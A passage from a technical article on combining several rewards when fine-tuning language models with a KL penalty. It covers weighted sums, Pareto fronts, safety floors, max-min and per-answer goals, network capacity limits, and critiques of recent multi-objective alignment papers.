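where ha is the text with the token added. The reward depends on the finished response, so the model has to learn how each token affects what can follow. A tilt based only on a token's immediate reward would leave almost every token's probability unchanged.

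Some developers always take a finished model's most probable next token, which makes the policy deterministic. For a single prompt, this brings back the dented front. Over many prompts, it does less harm to the average rewards. Suppose a thousand equally common prompts each have the responses A, B and C from the three-response example. A deterministic policy can answer A to 500 of them and B to the rest, for average raw rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which beats answering C every time. Other splits reach points all along the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), in steps of 0.001 in each reward. Because these prompts have identical rewards, however, weighted sums select the points in between only when A and B tie.

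### Chance events after the first choice

When a model acts as an agent, it may run a search, query a database or ask a user a question, and then read a result it could not have predicted. The interaction is still a tree, but the model controls only some of the branches, and the environment determines the others with fixed probabilities. The prompt is also a chance event, but it comes before the model's first choice, so in the one-step setting we could solve a separate problem for each prompt.

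Weighted sums still reach every Pareto-optimal policy if every policy is available. Choosing between two policies by a coin toss before the interaction starts gives the average of their expected rewards, and the history-weighted recipe turns this mixture into a single policy. The environment's probabilities are the same under every policy, so they cancel when we calculate the KL divergence of the policy's distribution over interactions from the reference model's, leaving only the log ratios for the model's own actions. This divergence is convex in the policy's distribution over interactions, so the rest of the earlier proof applies unchanged. In processes whose states recur, the same argument works with occupancy measures, because the expected sum of the per-step KL penalties is convex in μ.

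The simple tilt formula fails when the environment responds randomly. Multiplying the probability of each complete interaction by exp(w·r/β) makes good choices more likely, but it also makes favorable random outcomes more likely, and no policy can change the environment's probabilities. Suppose a model can use one of two tools. For the chosen weights, the first tool always gives a weighted reward of 0.6, while the second gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. The reference model uses each tool half the time, and β is 0.1.

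| Policy | Probability of the second tool | Weighted reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tool probabilities from the simple tilt | 0.965 | 0.45 |
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Optimal policy | 0.269 | 0.56 |

The simple tilt favors the risky tool because it treats a reward of 1 as something the model can choose. It also assigns that tool a success rate of more than 99.99%, when the true rate is 50%. A model that copied only the tilt's probabilities for the two tools would do worse than the reference model.

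The correct formula replaces the reward of a complete interaction with an expectation:

π_w(a|h) ∝ π_ref(a|h) · exp( Q_w(h, a)/β )

Here Q_w(h, a) is the expected weighted reward after action a, minus the expected penalty for later drift, if the model continues optimally. In the example it is 0.6 for the first tool and 0.5 for the second. Lu, Herman and Yu use an entropy term and derive an optimal policy of the same form, but without the reference model. If the environment responds predictably, as a calculator does, there is no randomness to average over, so the simple tilt is again correct for the whole interaction.

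The expectation makes Pareto-optimal policies harder to recognize. For a plain response, the log ratios between the policy and the reference model give the direct test described earlier. After a chance event, the test must also subtract luck, which is the best achievable score given the actual outcome minus the average of that score over all possible outcomes. Calculating this requires a model of the environment or a good estimate of Q_w. Q_w also depends on the policy's later choices, which depend on the weights, so multiplying powers of two optimal policies and rescaling no longer generally gives the optimal policy for the averaged weights.

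The objectives must also share one environment. This condition fails if a developer tests an agent in two simulators that respond differently to the same actions and treats each score as a separate objective. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that weights still exist for every Pareto-optimal policy if policies can use their full history. But maximizing even an equally weighted sum of two such scores is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that solves every case efficiently. Memory can also improve the scores. In one example from the book-length notes, a policy that switches actions after the first step earns 0.5 in the first environment and 4 in the second, while a memoryless policy that earns 0.5 in the first earns only 3.2 in the second. A language model has the necessary memory as long as the whole interaction fits in its context window.

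## Worst-case goals, minimum standards and the quality of single answers

Few developers think of their goals as weighted sums. One may want the most helpful model that meets a safety standard, while another may want the lowest of several scores to be as high as possible. Although these goals are nonlinear, some weighted sum of the rewards still produces the best policy if the goal concerns the policy's expected rewards. Critics of weighted sums often cite such goals, and their criticism has more force if the goal concerns each answer separately, because there may then be no weights on the original rewards that produce the best policy.

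### Goals for expected rewards

Suppose a developer rates each policy by a function u of its penalized rewards, and u never falls when a reward rises. With finitely many possible responses, each policy off the front is dominated by some Pareto-optimal policy, which rates at least as high. So if a best policy exists, at least one is on the front, where every policy is a weighted tilt. This holds even if u has kinks or jumps.

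If u is smooth, the right weights are proportional to its slopes at the best point. The developer doesn't know those slopes in advance because they depend on that point. A nonlinear goal of this kind therefore gives a way to choose weights, and for some common goals the weights are easy to calculate.

### A floor's multiplier is a weight

A floor is a minimum standard for an expected reward. For example, a developer might maximize R_1 − βK while requiring R_2 to be at least b. The usual method attaches a multiplier μ ≥ 0 to the floor and maximizes

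R_1 + μ(R_2 − b) − βK

For a fixed μ, the best policy is the tilt for the combined reward r_1 + μr_2, so the multiplier μ is the weight on the second reward when the first has a weight of one. Because these weights add up to more than one, the solution lies on the front for a lower penalty strength, β/(1 + μ). If the floor applied to J_2 instead of R_2, the penalty strength would stay at β.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, show that the right multiplier minimizes a convex function:

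D(μ) = β · average over prompts x of ln Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r_1 + μ(r_2 − b))/β )

The slope of D at μ is the tilted policy's expected R_2 minus the floor b. A negative slope means the policy falls below the floor, so μ must rise. At the minimum of D, the policy meets the floor exactly, unless it already meets or exceeds the floor at μ = 0, in which case the minimum is at μ = 0. The method requires that some policy exceed every floor at once.

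Estimating D requires only scored samples from the reference model, so developers can find μ before training and then train once in the ordinary way on the combined reward. Older methods alternate between updating the model and adjusting the multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the same one-dimensional minimization to steer a model as it generates text. For several objectives, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sums the rewards, with multipliers on those that have floors and chosen weights on the others.

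In the three-response example with β = 0.5, putting all the weight on the first reward gives an R_2 of 0.178. A floor of 0.3 on R_2 requires a multiplier of about 0.50 and gives raw rewards of (0.651, 0.300). Weights of 0.67 and 0.33 produce the same policy at a penalty strength of 0.33. The multiplier also measures how quickly the best value of R_1 − βK falls as the floor rises, so raising the floor by 0.01 would lower that value by about 0.005.

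### The weights behind a worst-case goal

A max-min goal is to make the lowest expected reward as high as possible, after subtracting the penalty. The lowest of several numbers is also their lowest weighted average, since that average puts all its weight on the lowest number. The goal is therefore

max over π of min over w of [ w·R(π) − βK(π) ]

The expression in brackets is linear in w and concave in π, so the minimax theorem lets us swap the maximum and the minimum. For fixed w, the best policy is the tilt π_w, and its score is the average of β ln Z_w(x) over prompts. The max-min weights therefore minimize

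F(w) = β · average over prompts x of ln Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( w·r(x, y)/β )

F is β times the log-partition function at w/β, so it is convex, and its slope with respect to w_i is the tilt's R_i. Moving a little weight from a higher reward to a lower one therefore reduces F. So at the minimum, all rewards with positive weight are equal, and any reward with zero weight is at least as high.

The original three-response example is symmetric, so equal weights are the answer. Suppose instead that the reference model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B and C 0.2 each, with β still at 0.5.

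| Weight on the first reward | R_1 | R_2 | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.308 | 0.656 | 0.463 |
| 0.225 | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.423 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.275 | 0.482 |
| 1 | 0.908 | 0.074 | 0.813 |

Equal weights don't compensate for a reference model that already favors one reward, so they leave the second reward at 0.275, slightly below the reference model's 0.28. The max-min weights, 0.225 and 0.775, raise the lower reward to 0.481.

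Without a penalty, even the correct weights may not identify the max-min policy, because other policies can tie with it. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) show this in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* with the three actions from White's example, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The max-min policy takes the first two actions with equal probability. At the max-min weights of 1/2 each, always taking one of those two actions gives the same weighted sum but leaves one reward at zero. An entropy term of strength α breaks the tie and gives each of the two actions a probability of 1/(2 + exp(−1/(2α))), which approaches 1/2 as α shrinks.

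### Tchebycheff weighting and control

Tchebycheff weighting (spelled Chebyshev in the submarine experiments) minimizes the largest weighted shortfall, max_i c_i (J_i^max − J_i), where J_i^max is the best value any policy achieves on objective i and the c_i are positive weights. When two rewards conflict, their weighted shortfalls are equal at the solution, so the developer's choice of c sets the ratio between the unweighted shortfalls.

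*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* recommends Tchebycheff weighting, even though it also proves that, among stochastic policies, linear weights already reach every Pareto-optimal one. The argument for Tchebycheff weighting is that it gives better control where the front is flat. Mixtures there tie under linear weights, as those of A and B did without a penalty, but under Tchebycheff weighting every mixture between the ends has its own choice of c.

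A KL penalty removes these ties, so this argument is weaker for fine-tuning, but it still partly holds when β is small. In the three-response example at β = 0.05, a linear weight of 0.527 was enough to make A three times as likely as B. The corresponding Tchebycheff weight is about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for equal odds, so it is much easier to set.

The maximum in the formula has a kink, which makes training harder, so some methods replace it with a smooth approximation. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) proves that if the achievable set is a convex polytope, each choice of positive weights in the smooth version gives one Pareto-optimal reward vector, and these vectors together make up the Pareto front. In language-model experiments, *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) found that the smooth version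 was more stable and performed better than the original.

### A nonlinear goal as a series of linear ones

Xiong and Singh handle a wider family of goals by combining nonnegative penalized rewards as (Σ α_i J_i^p)^(1/p), where the α_i are importance weights and p is at most 1. Setting p = 1 gives a weighted sum, while p = −∞ gives the lowest reward. Intermediate values favor balance to different degrees.

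Their algorithm, MOPO, optimizes this formula indirectly by solving an ordinary weighted-sum problem in each round. It calculates the resulting vector of penalized rewards, averages it with those from earlier rounds, and finds the acceptable vector closest to that average. The gap between the two gives the weights for the next round, so rewards that are further behind get more weight.

The theoretical version returns an even mixture of the policies from all rounds. The practical version averages the weights instead, which avoids mixing different tilts. It needs no further training because it combines one already trained policy per reward using MOD, the geometric mixing described earlier.

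Xiong and Singh tested the practical version of MOPO for seven rounds on Llama 2 7B, with reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. For harmlessness and helpfulness, with p = 0.5 and equal importance weights, MOPO's final distance from the acceptable set was 0.015, compared with 0.103 for MOD using the importance weights directly. For harmlessness and humor, the distances were almost equal, at 0.720 for MOPO and 0.723 for MOD. MOPO's policies are MOD policies with different weights, so any gain comes from choosing better weights for a weighted sum.

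The worst-case results are mixed, although the paper describes MOPO as better. With harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of MOPO's two rewards was 0.034, compared with −0.135 for an earlier max-min method. With harmlessness and humor, the earlier method did better, at 1.146 compared with 1.097 for MOPO.

Another baseline applied the p = 0.5 formula to the rewards of each answer and trained on the result. It finished 1.314 from the acceptable set in the harmlessness and helpfulness test above. Xiong and Singh suggest that training suffered because the method had to replace negative rewards with zero. The baseline also optimized the quality of individual answers, while the test measured average rewards, so the comparison is mismatched.

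### When each answer matters

Suppose that in the three-response example the first reward measures helpfulness and the second measures harmlessness. Response A is a complete but reckless answer, B is a refusal, and C is a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details. A policy that gives A half the time and B the other half has a higher expected value than C on both rewards, but many developers would prefer C.

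One way to express this preference is to score each answer by the lower of its two rewards. A and B then score 0, and C scores 0.4. The table shows the effect of training on this score at β = 0.5, with the original reference probabilities of 1/3 each.

| Policy | Probability of C | R_1 and R_2 (each) | Average lower reward | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.133 | 0 |
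| Tilt with equal weights | 0.290 | 0.471 | 0.116 | 0.004 |
| Tilt by the lower reward | 0.527 | 0.447 | 0.211 | 0.079 |

The last policy has lower expected values of both rewards than the other two and drifts further from the reference model, so it is off the Pareto front. Maximizing a weighted sum of the two rewards can't produce it. For any weights and β, a weighted tilt gives C less than its reference probability of 1/3, because the exponentials for A and B average at least exp(0.5/β), while C's is exp(0.4/β). Training with equal weights lowers the average of each answer's lower reward below the reference model's.

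Max-min on expected rewards and the per-answer score differ because the first averages over answers and then takes the minimum, while the second takes the minimum before averaging. The order doesn't matter for a weighted sum, but as *AETDICE* (2026) notes, it does for a nonlinear function. Applying the function to the average rewards gives the scalarized expected return, and averaging the function's values over answers gives the expected scalarized return.

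Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, illustrate the difference with a patient who wants a treatment to be both effective and comfortable. The patient rates each outcome by the product of the two scores. One treatment gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives (0.45, 0.45). The first has a higher average on both objectives, but its product is always 0, compared with 0.2025 for the second. A patient who will have the treatment only once has good reason to choose the second, even though it is Pareto-dominated in expected reward.

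For a concave utility, the average of the utilities is never higher than the utility of the averages. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* that a policy can maximize the utility of the averages while its average utility is zero. Averages suit goals such as limiting the total cost of running a model, but they are less suitable for safety, since refusing one person does nothing for another who receives a dangerous answer.

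Weighted sums still work for per-answer goals if developers treat the lower of each answer's rewards as a separate score. The expected value of this score is linear in the policy, and the best policy is the tilt for that score. If developers add the score to the list of objectives, weighted sums reach the whole front for the new list. They fail in the table because the original list omits something the developer cares about.

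For long interactions, the developer must also choose whether to apply the utility to the total rewards or to the rewards at each step, a distinction drawn in *It's a matter of timescale* (2026). The two are the same when the interaction is a single response. In a conversation, the choice determines whether every reply must be balanced or only the conversation as a whole. If only the whole matters, the best next step depends on the rewards already earned. In an example from Peng, Tian and Fain, an agent that rates outcomes by the product of two rewards would normally prefer a future worth (1, 1) to one worth (10, 0), but it would prefer the second if it had already earned (0, 10).

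### Rewards that act like a logical "and"

Taking the lower reward is only one way to require an answer to be good in every respect. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose another for reward models trained on comparisons. They call an answer good on a property if a judge would prefer it to a chosen baseline answer. The reward model implies a probability for this, σ(r_i − b_i), where b_i is the baseline's reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). They train on the sum of the logarithms:

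u = Σ_i ln σ(r_i − b_i)

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the judgements on different properties are independent for a given prompt and answer, u is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on every property. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by this probability raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the optimal policy is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the answer being good on every property.

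Suppose one answer has a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two properties, while another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Raw rewards are log odds, so adding them multiplies the odds. The product is 81 for both answers, so their raw sums are equal. The joint probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so at β = 1 the transformed reward favors the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless. They counted an answer as a success only if it beat the starting model's median on both rewards. The transformed sum did clearly better than the raw sum, even at the best of the nine weight settings they tried for the raw sum. At high drift from the starting model, part of the gain came from less exploitation of errors in the reward model, because the transformation flattens very high rewards. Such exploitation is limited at low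 drift, so the gain there is better evidence that the transformation favors answers that do well on both rewards. The result is consistent with the claim that raw weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off between average raw rewards, because the test scored individual answers rather than averages.

The baseline answer is essential because comparison data determine only the differences between the rewards of answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt therefore does not change how well they fit the data. The constant has no effect on a weighted tilt, but it changes the result of a nonlinear transformation. When Wang and colleagues used the log-sigmoid without a baseline for each prompt, performance on helpfulness was worse than with the raw reward.

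OpenAI used a simpler way to require both helpfulness and safety in its deployed model GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives each answer a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and trains on their product, h · s. A seriously unsafe answer has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A safe but useless answer also gets a reward of 0, so the product alone doesn't rank it above a dangerous one. Safe alternatives and well-explained refusals therefore count toward the helpfulness score.

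In a controlled comparison, the new method was safer than refusal training on requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. The test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. But the two models also learned from different examples before reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

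### From average limits to limits on every answer

Like other goals for expected rewards, floors allow good answers to make up for bad ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their example has two prompts and a cost model in which any cost above zero is unsafe. If the answers have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though one answer is unsafe. In one of their experiments, the starting model had an average cost below the limit while nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer.

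They replace each cost C with max(C, 0), so that a very safe answer no longer offsets an unsafe one. Further training with this version reduced the number of unsafe answers. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also starts with the aim of limiting the cost of each output, but then limits the expected cost instead, as many earlier papers did, because that is easier to optimize.

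With a strict limit on every answer, the optimal policy removes the unsafe answers from the reference distribution, reweights the rest by reward and renormalizes. This requires the reference model to give at least one safe answer to every prompt with positive probability. The limit can force the policy far from the reference model. If the reference model answers a prompt safely only half the time, any policy that always answers it safely has a KL divergence from the reference of at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on that prompt.

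### Do weighted sums erase priorities?

In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that weighted sums cannot recover policies in non-convex regions of the Pareto front and can let a high score on one value hide a critical violation of another. They call for hard constraints or strict priorities among values.

Weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal policy in KL-regularized fine-tuning when every distribution over responses is available. However, the criticism that they let a high score on one reward make up for a low score on another is largely right about individual answers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy optimized for any weighted sum gives every answer at least exp(−1/β) times its reference probability, even with all the weight on safety. That factor is 14% at β = 0.5, but falls to about two in a billion at β = 0.05. Requiring a minimum average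 safety score doesn't solve the problem either, because it amounts to using another weighted sum.

Whether a weighted sum can give safety strict priority over helpfulness depends mainly on how the two are scored. It can when harm has only a few distinct levels. Suppose helpfulness ranges from 0 to 1, and the safety score is −10 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, every compliant answer has a higher weighted score than every violating one. If harm varies continuously, a large gain in helpfulness can always outweigh a small enough increase in harm, so a strict priority needs a separate rule.

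Bao and colleagues also tested four models on 91 prompts involving conflicting values, disagreement between groups or missing information. Only 13.7% of the responses handled the problem the way the researchers recommend. This is evidence that current models deal poorly with such cases, but the test did not compare ways of combining rewards, so it doesn't show that weighted sums cause the poor responses.

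### One standard overall or one for each prompt

Averaging over prompts can hide problems, just as averaging over answers can. The usual objective, as Kim and colleagues state it, averages rewards over all prompts, so it requires the same weights at every prompt, as shown earlier. If a developer instead asks for a policy that is Pareto-optimal at each prompt separately, any tilt with positive penalty strength qualifies, even if its weights change from prompt to prompt.

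Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has only responses A and B, with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1). The reference model gives A a probability of 0.75 at one prompt and 0.25 at the other, and β is 0.5.

| Policy | Weight on the first reward at each prompt | Average R_1 and R_2 (each) | Lower expected reward at each prompt | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the lower average | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
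| Best for the lower reward at each prompt | 0.225 and 0.775 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.144 |

When rewards are averaged over prompts, the reference model is already the max-min solution, because its bias at one prompt cancels its bias at the other. Applying max-min to each prompt separately removes both biases and doubles the lower expected reward at each prompt. As in the earlier two-prompt example, the extra drift from the reference model puts the policy off the Pareto front for averaged rewards, but that is a reasonable trade-off if each prompt's users need both qualities.

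Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, take this approach during generation. For each block of tokens, their method samples several candidates from the reference model and estimates the rewards each would lead to. It then calculates the max-min weights for that prompt and partial response, and keeps the candidate with the highest weighted estimate. In tests with up to ten objectives, it achieved higher worst-case rewards than the methods they compared it with.

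Max-min at each prompt also depends on how the rewards are calibrated. If one reward model adds 2 to its score for every answer to a particular prompt, a fixed-weight tilt doesn't change, but a different reward may now be the lowest. The method would then shift its weights because of an arbitrary constant. A worst-case goal for each prompt therefore needs a meaningful zero point for every reward.

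## What changes when the policy is a trained network

The proof that weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal policy assumes the policy can be any distribution over responses. No real network can represent all of these distributions, and training may stop before it finds the best policy the network can represent. Either problem can leave gaps in a sweep over weights. Several recent papers attribute such gaps to the weighted sum and propose replacements, but differences in training explain most of their evidence at least as well.

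### Two tokens chosen independently

Suppose a response has two tokens, each 0 or 1, and the policy chooses them independently. It picks 0 with probability a in the first position and b in the second. One reward pays 1 for "00", the other pays 1 for "11", and the reference model is uniform. The raw rewards are then

R_1 = ab and R_2 = (1 − a)(1 − b)

A policy that chooses two tokens independently can always output 00 or always output 11, but it can't represent an even mixture of the two, because in that mixture the second token always matches the first. An ordinary language model can represent the mixture because it chooses the second token based on the first. The independent policy is a simple example of a network too limited to represent the mixtures that the proof uses.

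Replacing a and b with their average p never lowers either penalized reward, because p² ≥ ab, (1 − p)² ≥ (1 − a)(1 − b), and K is convex. Every Pareto-optimal policy in this class therefore uses the same p in both positions. The reference model, with p = 1/2, is Pareto-optimal at every β, because raising p lowers R_2, lowering p lowers R_1, and either change adds drift.

Only equal weights could select the reference model, since with any other weights a small shift towards the favored response raises the score. At equal weights, the policy with p = 1/2 + s scores

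1/4 + s² − βK

K is at least 4s² and is very close to it when s is small. If β is below 1/4, a small shift in either direction therefore raises the score, so no weights select the reference model. If β is 1/4 or more, no shift raises the score, and equal weights select the reference model. The table shows some of the available policies at β = 0.1.

| p | R_1 | R_2 | K (nats) | J_1 | J_2 | Score at equal weights |
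|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.063 | 0.262 | 0.536 | 0.036 | 0.286 |
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.010 | 0.736 | 0.736 | −0.064 | 0.336 |
| 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.000 | 1.301 | 0.856 | −0.130 | 0.363 |

At equal weights, the two best policies have p ≈ 0.007 and p ≈ 0.993. Sweeping over all the weights reaches only policies with p at least this close to 0 or 1. The front for this class runs from p ≈ 0.00005 to p ≈ 0.99995, so the sweep misses nearly all of it. With a stronger penalty (β ≥ 1/4), the curvature of K outweighs that of the rewards, and weighted sums reach the whole front.

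The missing policies are good only compared with other policies in this class. If every distribution were available, equal weights at β = 0.1 would give a penalized reward of 0.431 on each objective, compared with 0.250 for the reference model. An operator could get almost exactly the same result by tossing a coin for each prompt to choose between the two lopsided policies, which is the remedy Hu and colleagues propose for narrow networks. Limited capacity also lowers the achievable penalized reward when there is no gap. At β = 0.3, equal weights select the reference model, which still scores 0.250, while the best unrestricted policy scores 0.344.

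### How much capacity is enough

If a network can't represent the weighted tilt, perfect training selects the available policy with the smallest KL divergence from it, because a policy's weighted objective falls short of the tilt's by β times that divergence. In the two-token example at β = 0.1, the equal-weight tilt gives "00" and "11" a probability of 0.497 each. The reference model is 1.81 nats from this tilt, while the policy with p = 0.993 is only 0.69 nats away. The divergence is large when a policy often gives responses that are unlikely under the tilt, here "01" and "10", so training favors policies that concentrate on one good response.

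A network that can closely approximate every tilt can achieve nearly the same rewards. If, for each set of weights, the network can represent a policy within δ nats of the tilt, perfect training finds such a policy. By Pinsker's inequality, each raw reward then differs from its value under the tilt by at most √(δ/2) times the reward's range. For δ = 0.01, that is about 7% of the range.

Hu and colleagues study linear networks that compress the input into q shared numbers, then predict each of k quantities from them with a separate output layer. If q is at least k, the network can fit every quantity as well as any linear model could, so the Pareto front is a single point. If q is smaller, fitting one quantity better can make the fit to another worse, because they all depend on the same q numbers.

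With only one shared number, the network's success on a task depends on the square of that number's alignment with the task's best prediction. Squaring removes the sign, so the achievable results form several surfaces, one for each pattern of signs, counting a pattern and its reverse as the same. Three tasks give four surfaces. In Hu and colleagues' example, three of these surfaces meet in a valley, with the most balanced solution at the bottom. This solution is Pareto-optimal, but for any choice of weights, moving up one of the surfaces gives a higher weighted sum.

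The front stays on a single surface exactly when one can reverse the signs of some tasks' best predictions so that no two tasks' predictions have a negative inner product. Reversing one sign is always enough for two tasks, so the front can fail to stay on a single surface only when there are at least three.

Hu and colleagues' networks are only partly comparable to language models. Their tasks conflict because the networks lack capacity, so a wide enough network removes the conflict. But two reward models can disagree about the same response however large the language model is. Extra capacity then lets the language model reach more of the curved front from earlier sections, but doesn't reduce that front to a point.

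Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning needs little capacity. Zhong and colleagues used low-rank adapters, which leave a model's original weight matrices fixed and add a small trainable correction to each. In preliminary experiments, a rank-4 correction performed about as well as retraining all 7 billion parameters of a model. But the two models could perform similarly on average without either being close to a tilt.

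### Training that stops short

Even a network that can represent the tilted policy may not learn it. If training with weights w stops at a weighted objective ε below the maximum, the learned policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy is ε/β nats. For ε = 0.005, that is 0.01 nats at β = 0.5 and 0.1 nats at β = 0.05. By Pinsker's inequality, each expected reward could then differ from its value under the tilted policy by up to 7% of the reward's range at β = 0.5 and 22% at β = 0.05. Two runs with similar objective values can therefore end at more widely separated trade-offs when β is small.

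Such shortfalls are common enough to affect comparisons between methods. As described earlier, checkpoints from PPO and GRPO earned clearly less reward than the theoretical limit for their drift. A method that trains more efficiently can therefore beat a weighted-sum baseline even if weighted sums can, in principle, reach the same policies.

Researchers in multi-task learning had a similar dispute. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared specialized optimizers with minimizing the sum of the task losses. With standard regularization and stabilization techniques, the plain sum matched or beat the specialized methods on popular supervised and reinforcement learning problems. The paper's analysis suggests that many of those methods work partly as regularizers. Hu and colleagues reply with theory and an experiment on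 real data in which specialized optimizers found balanced solutions that weighted sums missed. The two results are compatible because a network can be too narrow for one problem and wide enough for another.

### Changing the weights during training

Lu and colleagues make the most detailed case against fixed weights for language models. One of their two reasons for expecting fixed weights to fail is the standard warning, for which they cite the 2013 survey by Roijers and others and a later guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning. But the survey does not apply the warning to policies that may randomize.

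Their other reason is that the objectives depend on a network's parameters in a highly nonlinear, nonconvex way. This can make training difficult, but the shape of the front depends only on which distributions the network can represent. For example, expected reward is nonconvex in the parameters of a softmax over three adjustable numbers, yet the softmax can produce every distribution that gives all three responses positive probability. A gap can occur only if the network can't represent some distributions, as in the two-token example.

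The hypervolume method, one of the two proposed, keeps the weights fixed but multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest checkpoint extends the set of undominated results. For a fixed penalty, this has the same effect as changing β. Standard GRPO divides the rewards for each group of answers by their standard deviation, which cancels a common factor. If the implementation kept that step, the method had no direct effect in the GRPO runs.

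The gradient-based method starts with equal weights and changes them during training. At each step, it computes the gradient of every objective with respect to the parameters. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points in a direction that also helps the others. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, the theory assumes that the step sizes have a finite sum. With bounded gradients, this also makes the weights converge, so late in training the method is close to ordinary training with fixed weights.

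The main experiments used GRPO and two other reinforcement learning algorithms to train Qwen3-8B on Math500, a set of mathematics problems. The three fixed-weight baselines gave accuracy a weight of 0.5, 0.334 or 0.25 and split the rest about equally between conciseness and clarity. The table shows the GRPO results, each averaged over the undominated checkpoints from training.

| Weights | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
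|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| Fixed, favoring accuracy | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favoring efficiency | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Fixed, favoring efficiency, in the hypervolume experiment | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |

The gradient-based method gave answers about a fifth shorter than its own baselines, with equal or better accuracy and higher clarity. But fixed weights gave almost the same results in the same paper's other experiment, shown in the last row. The two experiments used different learning-rate schedules, and the gradient-based one also effectively disabled clipping, which normally limits the size of each update. Fixed weights could therefore produce similar results under other training settings.

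Results with the other algorithms were mixed. With REINFORCE, the gradient-based method raised accuracy to 0.802, from 0.764 for the best baseline, and improved the other two measures. With RLOO, it gave shorter and clearer answers but was less accurate than the efficiency-focused baseline (0.820 compared with 0.830). The hypervolume method improved all three measures in some settings and made answers longer in others. Lu and colleagues also report better trade-offs on algebra problems, on a test of secure database code, and with DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama models.

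These experiments are a weak test of the claim about KL-regularized policies. In the gradient-based runs, Lu and colleagues left the KL penalty out of the reward so that the total reward would stay linear in the separate objectives, although their list of settings includes a KL coefficient of 0.001. They plot KL divergences between models trained with different weights, but they don't report how far each model drifted from the starting model or match the models on that distance.

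The rewards may also conflict very little. The accuracy, conciseness and clarity rewards are each 0 or 1, so an answer that is correct, short and clear earns the maximum on all three. If the model can write such an answer to every problem, all positive weights have the same optimum without a KL penalty. The conciseness reward also changes during training, because it compares an answer's length with the average length of earlier answers.

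The gains do show that changing the weights during training can make it more efficient. Conciseness improved quickly and then levelled off, so shifting weight to accuracy made later updates more useful. With GRPO, the checkpoints on the front appeared after 62.6 steps on average, compared with 71.5 for the baselines. Lu and colleagues also found that their methods helped little with two instruction-tuned models whose accuracy fell as their answers became shorter. If the advantage came from reaching a dented part of the front, we would expect it to be clearest where objectives conflict, as they did in these models.

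### Other recent claims

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites Hu and colleagues as evidence that weighted sums miss balanced solutions. Its method, GAPO, builds on an algorithm that looks for an update that improves every objective at once and stops when none exists. GAPO rescales the gradients so that objectives with more room to improve receive more of the update.

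Such a method has an advantage when the network is too limited. In the two-token example, it could stop anywhere on the front, including in the gap that weighted sums miss. When every distribution is available, though, any policy the method stops at is also optimal for some weighted sum.

On Mistral-7B, GAPO scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, while the same algorithm without rescaling scored 7.34 and 5.94. Li and colleagues compared weighted sums with P-GAPO, a variant that scales each gradient to length one and then adds the gradients with the user's weights. P-GAPO did better than the weighted sum when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8.

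A dented front would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. The plot shows raw scores, so ruling out the harmless kind of dent described earlier would require each model's drift. P-GAPO also uses the weights differently. On the Pareto front, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so with exact gradients and unequal weights, the larger weight always determines the direction of the update, and the policy moves to the end of the front. Its intermediate results must therefore depend partly on noise in the gradients and on when training stopped.

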